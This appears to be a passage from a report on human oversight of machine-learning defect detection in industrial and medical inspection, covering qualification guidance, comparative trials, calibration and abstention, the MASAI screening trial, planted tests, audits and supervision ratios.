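Software updates are a problem because nobody has tested the new version. Running it on the old test recordings takes little effort, but if the developers used the old version's misses to improve the new one, those recordings are no longer a blind test. ASTM's (2021) guide to software that helps inspectors recognise defects covers only systems whose code and settings stay fixed after qualification.

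Software can also repeat one error across a whole fleet. Suppose a detector and an inspector each miss 5 percent of cracks. If the human misses were random, only 1 crack in 8,000 would get past three different inspectors. But a program that misses a crack because of its shape will probably miss it every time, and so will every copy at other sites. Human misses aren't fully random either, since some cracks are hard for everyone, but inspectors differ enough that a second one may find what the first missed.

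### ENIQ's guidance on machine learning

Europe's nuclear industry has written guidance on these problems through the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ). *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes four uses of the software: checking an analysis that a person has already done, alerting a person who still examines all the data, selecting the data that a person examines, and doing the whole analysis alone.

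ENIQ concludes that all four uses need qualification. Even in the first use, the software's results might influence the person's supposedly independent analysis. In the third, which resembles the arrangement at Ringhals, the inspection relies on the software alone for every area it doesn't mark, so qualification must focus on whether it finds and locates flaws. Software that works alone must also be qualified to identify the type of flaw and measure it.

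The developers have to freeze the software before qualification so it stops learning. ENIQ suggests that a second copy could keep learning from new inspections, but nobody may use its results until that copy has qualified too. The trial must be blind and use data the software has never processed. This helps to reveal overfitting, where software does well on its development data but fails on new defects. ENIQ also suggests treating kinds of flaw that were scarce in the training data as worst cases, even if people find them easily.

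ENIQ recommends watching the false alarm rate after qualification. Sound places far outnumber flaws, so if the software is given unfamiliar data, a rise in false alarms should show up before a rise in misses. This warning is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing about the misses. But it would have failed with the cracked pipe, because a network that classifies every image as sound gives no false alarms. A sudden fall in false alarms therefore deserves investigation as much as a rise.

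ENIQ's approach combines practical trials with a technical justification, a written case based on physics, modelling and earlier experiments. It does not depend on thousands of test flaws. The trial may require the software to find every flaw at or above a target size. *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* (Gandossi and Simola, 2007) describes the process as generally ending with a statement on whether there is high confidence in the inspection. An owner can't learn from such a statement whether the software misses 1 flaw in 20 or 1 in 1,000.

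With conventional methods, engineers can make up for a small number of test flaws by calculating which cracks will reflect the least sound. ENIQ expects the case for qualifying machine-learning software to rely more on experiments, so the number and variety of test flaws matter more, even though the qualification process is much the same. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) lists the machine-learning guidance among its recommended practices.

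### Neural networks against human inspectors

*Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with three experienced inspectors on the same 200 ultrasonic images, 86 of which showed cracks.

| | Crack size found with 90 percent probability | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 | 3.0 mm | 36 |
| Inspector 2 | 2.7 mm | 917 |
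| Inspector 3 | 5.6 mm | 2 |
| Neural network | 0.9 mm | 0 |

The network found every crack in the test, so its figure is the size of the smallest one. The paper labels these sizes a90/95 in one place and a90/50 in another, so their confidence level is unclear.

The second inspector had a strong response bias towards "crack", and the third towards "no crack". The network did better than all three on both measures, so its advantage was not just a different response bias.

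The network found the crack in all 86 cracked images, but this evidence is much narrower than it appears, because Virkkunen and colleagues made all the cracked images from recordings of three real cracks in one steel pipe. If the 86 images were independent, the result would show with 95 percent confidence that the network finds more than 96 percent of such cracks. The result would show only that it finds more than 36 percent if just the three original cracks count. The right figure lies between the two. Virkkunen and colleagues do not expect the network to work on cracks in general without further training.

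The inspectors also had only one viewing angle and an online tool that the researchers call unrealistic. The best inspector in an earlier group, which saw similar images, reached 1 millimetre with fewer than 20 false alarms, close to the network's result. Trueflaw, the company behind the Ringhals software, supplied the method for altering the crack recordings and the first version of the network.

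Other trials have used too few flaws to support removing the inspector. *Using Deep Learning to Automate the Detection of Flaws* (2021) reports that a network located at least part of every flaw in 18 ultrasonic scans of nuclear fuel channels. People then measured the flaws, and the study did not compare the network with human inspectors. Eighteen successes out of 18 show only that the network's success rate on such scans is above 84 percent. The commercial tool in the 2025 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission missed 3 of 40 flaws, which by the same method shows a detection rate above 81 percent. These results make a reasonable case for using software to assist analysts, but they fall far short of the 3,000 hits required in the last row of the table.

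### Do inspectors meet this standard?

The best objection to this is that no inspector has to find 3,000 cracks in a row. Many never take even the 29-crack test. For common methods, NASA lists standard flaw sizes that it expects most trained and certified inspectors to find with 90 percent probability at 95 percent confidence, and an inspector working to those sizes needs no individual test.

*A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) traced these sizes back to trials that the Space Shuttle's contractors had run by 1973. NASA's engineers commonly believed that 95 percent of inspectors could meet the standard. The survey reanalysed the trial data and estimated that only about half would meet it with X-rays, and 42 to 45 percent with ultrasound, depending on the shape of the crack.

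Equipment has improved since 1973, especially for ultrasound, so today's inspectors may do better. Parker and colleagues also know of no failure in nearly 50 years that resulted from using the standard sizes. That is good evidence that NASA's overall approach to safety has worked, but weak evidence that inspectors find the cracks, because the parts may rarely have contained cracks that large.

Bridge inspectors, who gave the same parts widely different ratings, would also struggle to pass a formal test. An owner who requires 3,000 hits from software but doesn't test the inspectors may keep the less reliable of the two. A fair test would compare the program with the inspector to see whether switching would let more dangerous defects through, and it would need far fewer than 3,000 defects.

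The absolute standard still matters in two situations. If present practice is too dangerous, software that merely matches it is not good enough. And if an owner wants to claim that a system needs no further checks, showing that it outperforms a tired inspector doesn't prove the claim.

### What a comparative trial would measure

In a fair trial, the software and the inspectors examine the same items under working conditions, without access to each other's results. Someone then uses a more accurate test on every item that either reported. Suppose this confirms 192 cracks.

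| | Inspector found it | Inspector missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Software found it | 150 | 30 |
| Software missed it | 12 | Unknown |

The 150 cracks that both the inspector and the software found don't show which of the two finds more. Of the 42 that only one of them found, the software found 30 and the inspector found 12. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would happen in fewer than 1 trial in 100, so a few hundred defects can be enough to show which finds more. The trial should also count false alarms and record the size of each crack, since 12 deep cracks may be more dangerous than 30 shallow ones.

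The effect of removing the inspector depends on how the owner inspects now. If the inspector works alone, replacing her with the software would find 30 cracks she would have missed, but miss 12 she would have found. If she and the software already both examine everything, removing her would find no additional cracks and would miss the 12 that only she finds.

The table's empty cell, for cracks that both missed, is the hardest to fill because nobody investigates an item that both have passed as sound. If their misses were unrelated, the number would be about 30 × 12 / 150, or 2.4, and the software would have found 180 of about 194 cracks, or 93 percent. But if another 40 cracks lie at an angle that reflects no sound back to the probe, neither the software nor the inspector finds them, and the three known numbers and the estimate of 2.4 don't change. The software's true detection rate is then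 180 out of 232, or 78 percent. It still finds more cracks than the inspector, but the owner badly overestimates how safe the cleared items are.

Only follow-up can reveal these cracks. The owner could cut open a random sample of cleared items or test them with a different physical method. In the drone example, about 1 in 20,000 cleared pictures showed a crack, so even perfect checkers would have to examine about 60,000 cleared pictures for a 95 percent chance of finding a crack.

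Failures in service, such as the broken rails that railroads report to FRA, also reveal missed defects, but they can take years to appear. If the owner updates the software during that time, the results will apply to a version no longer in use.

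## How should the work be divided so that human oversight adds safety?

Suppose two checkers examine 10,000 welds, of which 10 are cracked. Each checker misses 20 percent of cracked welds and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of sound ones, and their errors are unrelated. The checkers could be two people, two programs or one of each. The pair's performance depends on how the owner combines their answers.

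If either checker can report a defect, a crack gets through only when both miss it. The miss rate falls to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. A sound weld avoids a false alarm only when both pass it, so the false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent.

If the second checker sees only what the first has flagged, both have to find a crack before anyone reports it. Misses then rise to 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent, while false alarms fall to 0.05², or 0.25 percent.

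| Arrangement | Cracks missed, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 2 | 500 |
| Both examine everything, and either can report | 0.4 | 974 |
| The second examines only what the first flagged | 3.6 | 25 |

Reviewing alerts therefore removes false alarms, but finding missed defects requires a separate check of the items the first checker passed. If an owner hires a reviewer to catch more cracks but shows her only the detector's alerts, the inspection will catch fewer cracks than the detector would alone.

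### When both miss the same defects

The 4 percent figure assumes unrelated errors. If both checkers miss exactly the same cracks, the pair still misses 20 percent, even though both examined every weld. For cases in between, the share that both miss is

m² + k·m(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each checker and k is the correlation between their misses. With m at 0.2 and k at 0.5, the pair misses 12 percent.

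Breast screening offers some evidence on how far human and machine misses overlap. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) studied 119 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds after the first round missed them. Radiologists who re-examined the earlier mammograms found visible signs of cancer in 37 and nothing in the other 82, so another person looking at the same images would probably not have helped about two-thirds of these women.

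Software might do better on some of the cancers that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a program gave its highest risk score to 44.5 percent of interval cancers, so people and software seem to miss only some of the same cancers. However, a high score doesn't prove that the program responded to the cancer itself. Updating the program also mostly improved it on cancers that people were already finding. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent, but to no more of the interval cancers than the old version.

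An owner can also combine the two arrangements by letting either checker report a defect and then testing everything they report. German breast screening works in a similar way. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The final test has to be better than the first two checks. If a third checker with the same error rates made the final decision on the welds, the three together would miss 23 percent of the cracks, which is worse than one checker alone. With a final test that misses only 2 percent, the whole process would miss about 6 percent.

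### Which cases should go to a person?

If a person takes a separate look at everything, the software saves no labour. An owner who wants to save some can send a case to a person when

p × r × C > cost of review

Here p is the chance that the item has a defect the machine would pass, r is the chance that the person finds it, and C is the cost of a miss. Their product is the expected loss that the review prevents.

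Suppose a missed crack has a 1 percent chance of causing a collapse that costs $500 million, so C is $5 million. If r is 0.6 and a review costs $300, the review is worthwhile when p exceeds 300 / (0.6 × 5,000,000), which is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

In the drone survey of the bridge, about 1 in 20,000 of the cleared pictures showed a crack. Checking the site of each picture with an ultrasonic probe might cost $300 and would prevent an expected loss of only $150 per picture. Looking at a photograph for two minutes might cost $3, which lowers the threshold to 1 in a million. The inspector should therefore look at every picture, even if she would find only a tenth of the cracks. The same rule can justify a cheap look at everything and an expensive test of a few items.

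Owners can easily overestimate r because it applies only to the cracks that the software missed, which are rarer than cracks in general and may be fainter. An inspector who finds 80 percent of all cracks may find a much smaller share of these. If the inspector and the software both rely on a picture that doesn't show the crack, r is zero and the review is worthless, however much a collapse would cost.

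The rule also leaves out the errors a reviewer adds. If she wrongly reports 1 in 100 sound items as defective, and each false alarm costs $10,000 to resolve, each review costs another $100 on average.

### Probabilities that mean what they say

The rule needs well-calibrated probabilities. Among the items to which the software assigns a chance of 1 in 10,000, about 1 in 10,000 should have a defect that it would pass. If the true share is 1 in 1,000, a $300 review would prevent an expected loss of $3,000, but the software would not send the item to a person. Checking such small probabilities takes a lot of work. To show with 95 percent confidence that the share is below 1 in 10,000, an owner would have to test about 30,000 of these items without finding one missed defect.

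Abstention methods try to identify the cases that software can't judge reliably. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic version by 1970: the system gives an answer only if its most likely answer is probable enough, and otherwise passes the case on. This works poorly if the probabilities are too extreme, and Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that those of modern neural networks often are. A simple correction called temperature scaling removed much of the error. For a crack detector it is

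p(crack) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/T))

where s is the network's raw score and T is a number that engineers fit to cases with known answers. Suppose a picture scores −9.2. With T at 1, the chance of a crack is about 1 in 10,000. If the known cases show that T should be 2, the chance is about 1 in 100. The order of the pictures stays the same, but many more of them now qualify for review.

Conformal prediction, another method, doesn't require trustworthy probabilities. Suppose engineers run the detector on 99 known cracks that it has never processed, and let it clear only pictures that score lower than all 99. If the next crack comes from the same source as those 99, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. The chance that it scores lowest and is wrongly cleared is therefore at most 1 in 100. Guaranteeing at most 1 in 10,000 would require 9,999 known cracks.

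Engineers can also train several networks and have the system abstain when the networks disagree, or have it abstain when a new picture differs too much from the training data.

All of these methods become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, which is where an owner most needs them. Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both assume that new cases resemble the known ones. Several networks trained on the same saw cuts might all classify a cracked pipe as sound. A comparison with the training data may reveal that the pipe is unfamiliar, but it can miss an unfamiliar defect that barely changes a familiar picture. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested many such methods on data increasingly unlike the training data. Calibration got worse with every method, though it worsened least with groups of networks.

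Owners should therefore also set limits that don't depend on the software's own confidence. The Mars rover planners did this when they capped how far one visual odometry update could move the rover's estimated position. For the bridge software, the owner could list the steels, weld types and lighting conditions it has been qualified for, and send everything else to the inspector. Zhu and Cai propose a similar condition for AI agents, whose scope should widen only where there is evidence that failures can be detected and safely recovered from, and that people can stay in control. Gaube and colleagues stress that whoever takes over has to understand the situation, so when the software abstains, it should send the inspector the pictures and the reason.

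### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a planned division of work between radiologists and AI in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but could not see the software's marks on suspicious areas until the end of the reading. For roughly the riskiest 1 percent of examinations, they were told to recall the woman for more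 tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The researchers showed the scores early because they hoped radiologists would miss fewer cancers if they knew an examination was high-risk, and raise fewer false alarms if they knew it was low-risk. This approach uses the effect of prevalence on response bias instead of trying to remove it.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
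|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists with AI support did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 51 percent). *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a smaller difference that was not statistically significant, with 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it.

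The interval cancers are a better test of what screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 12 percent fewer with AI support, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. They designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and it met that standard. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, but the trial did not establish that AI support caused the difference.

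With AI support, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, and 11 fewer appeared between screenings. The higher share in the table's last row therefore comes mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of these would probably have stayed unnoticed until the next round, and some might never have caused harm. The least aggressive type of early cancer did not become more common, with 3 cases in each group, which makes it less likely that most of the extra cancers were harmless.

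The radiologists also often overruled the software, recalling only 38.9 percent of the women it had placed in the highest-risk group. Hernström and colleagues credit these decisions with keeping false alarms low. This is more encouraging than the results of the automation bias experiments, though the radiologists in MASAI were screening real patients with software that was not deliberately wrong.

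In the MASAI trial, the software usually replaced the second reader, but at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial is therefore no evidence that software can safely clear mammograms by itself. It also tested the scores, the marks and the division of readings as one package, so nobody can tell from the results which of them helped most.

### What transfers to equipment?

Having one person review every item, and a second person review only the riskiest, transfers well to inspections that now use two people but offers less to owners who use only one. Delta's technicians already review each drone photo once, so copying MASAI would add work.

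A railroad could also use the same trial design, randomly assigning sections of track to two inspection schedules and counting the rails that later break in service. This would avoid a weakness of the railroads' test programmes, which compared defect rates before and after several changes made at once.

MASAI's percentages do not transfer to bridge or reactor inspection. The trial used one manufacturer's X-ray machines, one AI product and a standard set of views, while bridges and reactor lids differ in shape, material and access. About 7 in 1,000 women had a cancer that screening found or that appeared later, but an analyst of reactor welds may work for years without seeing a real flaw. Sweden's cancer registry records the cancers that doctors diagnose after screening, whereas a missed crack can stay hidden for decades. Even with more than 100,000 women, the trial could not show whether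 interval cancers had really fallen, and no owner of a few reactors could run a trial that large.

Engineers do have one advantage over doctors. They can cut open a part that both the inspector and the software passed.

### Answering before seeing the software's result

Having people record an answer before they see the software's keeps them from simply copying it, but can also make them less likely to accept correct advice. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to give a provisional answer before they saw the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

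In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening study, the radiologists read mammograms without seeing any of the software's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software as an independent third reader. A high enough score sent a mammogram to the consensus conference even if no radiologist had selected it. This triple reading did better than conventional reading, as one would expect from adding an independent reading.

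Sometimes, however, it is better to show radiologists the software's results. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, one Swedish and one Hungarian, in which single or double reading with AI found 4 to 5 percent more cancers than double reading without it. The increase in MASAI was 29 percent, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the difference may be partly because radiologists could see the AI's information. This comparison is weak because the studies used different software.

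For inspections, hiding only the marks until the inspector has looked seems a sensible compromise. If the owner also records the inspector's first answer, it can count how often she changes her mind and how often she is right to do so.

### Planted defects

Airports use threat image projection to check whether screeners are paying attention. A computer inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately shows that it was a test, and she examines the bag again without the inserted image.

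Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system planted a threat in 2.9 percent of bags. The researchers compared the screeners' scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who found more planted images also found more smuggled items, but overall, screeners caught only 79 percent of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for planted images. The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners but overstate the share of real threats they find.

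One reason may be that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate a sample of these images. About a third looked unrealistic, according to Buser and colleagues.

A fair score also requires many tests. Buser and colleagues found that a rough comparison requires about 100 planted images per screener, and that an employer should have, on average, more than 200 before acting on one person's result. If our bridge inspector reviews 200 pictures per survey and 2.9 percent are tests, she will need about 17 surveys to reach 100 tests.

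The owner can also use planted defects to estimate r by inserting pictures of real cracks that the software is known to miss and counting how many the inspector finds. If she finds 60 out of 100, r is probably between 0.5 and 0.7 for cracks of that kind, though the airport results suggest it will be lower in real work.

Tests may improve detection as well as measure it. In one experiment from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for rare letters, and planted targets raised their detection of the real ones from 68.0 to 75.6 percent without a reliable rise in false alarms. But in another experiment, a letter that never appeared among the planted targets was no easier to find. Eye tracking suggested that people looked sooner at shapes like the planted ones but did not search more thoroughly. So planting ordinary cracks would probably not help an inspector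 notice a washed-out culvert.

### Audits of cleared items

A random audit sends a random sample of the items the software cleared to a person or a second test. Such audits are good at revealing a breakdown. If a dirty lens makes the software miss enough cracks that 1 in every 100 cleared items is cracked, a perfect auditor who checks 300 cleared items has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one crack. An auditor who finds only 60 percent of the cracks needs to check about 500 items for the same chance. Random audits can do little about misses as rare as those in the bridge survey, which would take tens of thousands of pictures to reveal.

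An owner can find more defects by re-inspecting the cleared items with the highest scores. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* tested this approach in a randomised trial of women whose mammograms had appeared normal. Those with AI scores in the top 6.9 percent were invited to take part, and half of the participants, chosen at random, received an MRI scan. MRI can reveal cancers that don't show on a mammogram, just as an ultrasonic probe can find cracks that don't show in a photograph.

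Choosing what to audit by score can miss the defects the software handles worst, because it may give them its lowest scores. Some of the audit should therefore stay random. As a similar safeguard at airports, national rules can require staff to search a set share of bags by hand, alongside the planted images.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

The robotics researchers Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate in 2003:

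number of robots = N / I + 1

N is how long a robot can work safely without attention, and I is how long the person needs to deal with it, including the time to understand the situation. If each robot can run for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can supervise 10 robots.

This is an upper limit because it assumes that the robots need attention one at a time. If each of the ten robots needs the supervisor a tenth of the time, at random moments, at least two will need her at once 26 percent of the time. With four robots, the figure is 5 percent. Both figures are too low if the robots share a problem, since low sun or a lost radio link could stop all of them together.

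How many robots one person should supervise depends on what happens while a robot waits. A crawler that stops on a bridge beam only loses time, but a drone hovering under the deck is using up its battery. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can stop a high-risk system safely, but this is of little use if the supervisor is busy with another robot. An owner should set the limit by testing several failures at once rather than by observing a normal day.

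### Returning to full inspection

The last safeguard is an automatic return to full inspection when results get worse, as the US track waiver requires when geometry defects exceed its limits. With an automatic rule, managers don't have to choose an expensive step under pressure. The trigger must cover defects that the reduced inspection might miss, so it should use results from planted tests and audits as well as the machine's own findings. A software update or a new material should trigger the return immediately.

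A numerical trigger is imprecise when defects are rare. Suppose audits find one missed defect a month on average, and the owner returns to full inspection after any month with three or more. Luck alone will cause this in 8 percent of months, or about once a year. If the true rate triples, the first month still has a 42 percent chance of not setting off the trigger. A lower trigger would react faster but cause more needless returns to full inspection.

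Full inspection also needs enough people to do it. When the software failed to process 342 examinations in MASAI, those women received standard double reading. That was easy because they were fewer than 1 in 100 of the AI group. If the software had failed for the whole group, the radiologists would have had to do about 79 percent more readings. A programme that had cut its staff to match the lighter workload could not have done them.
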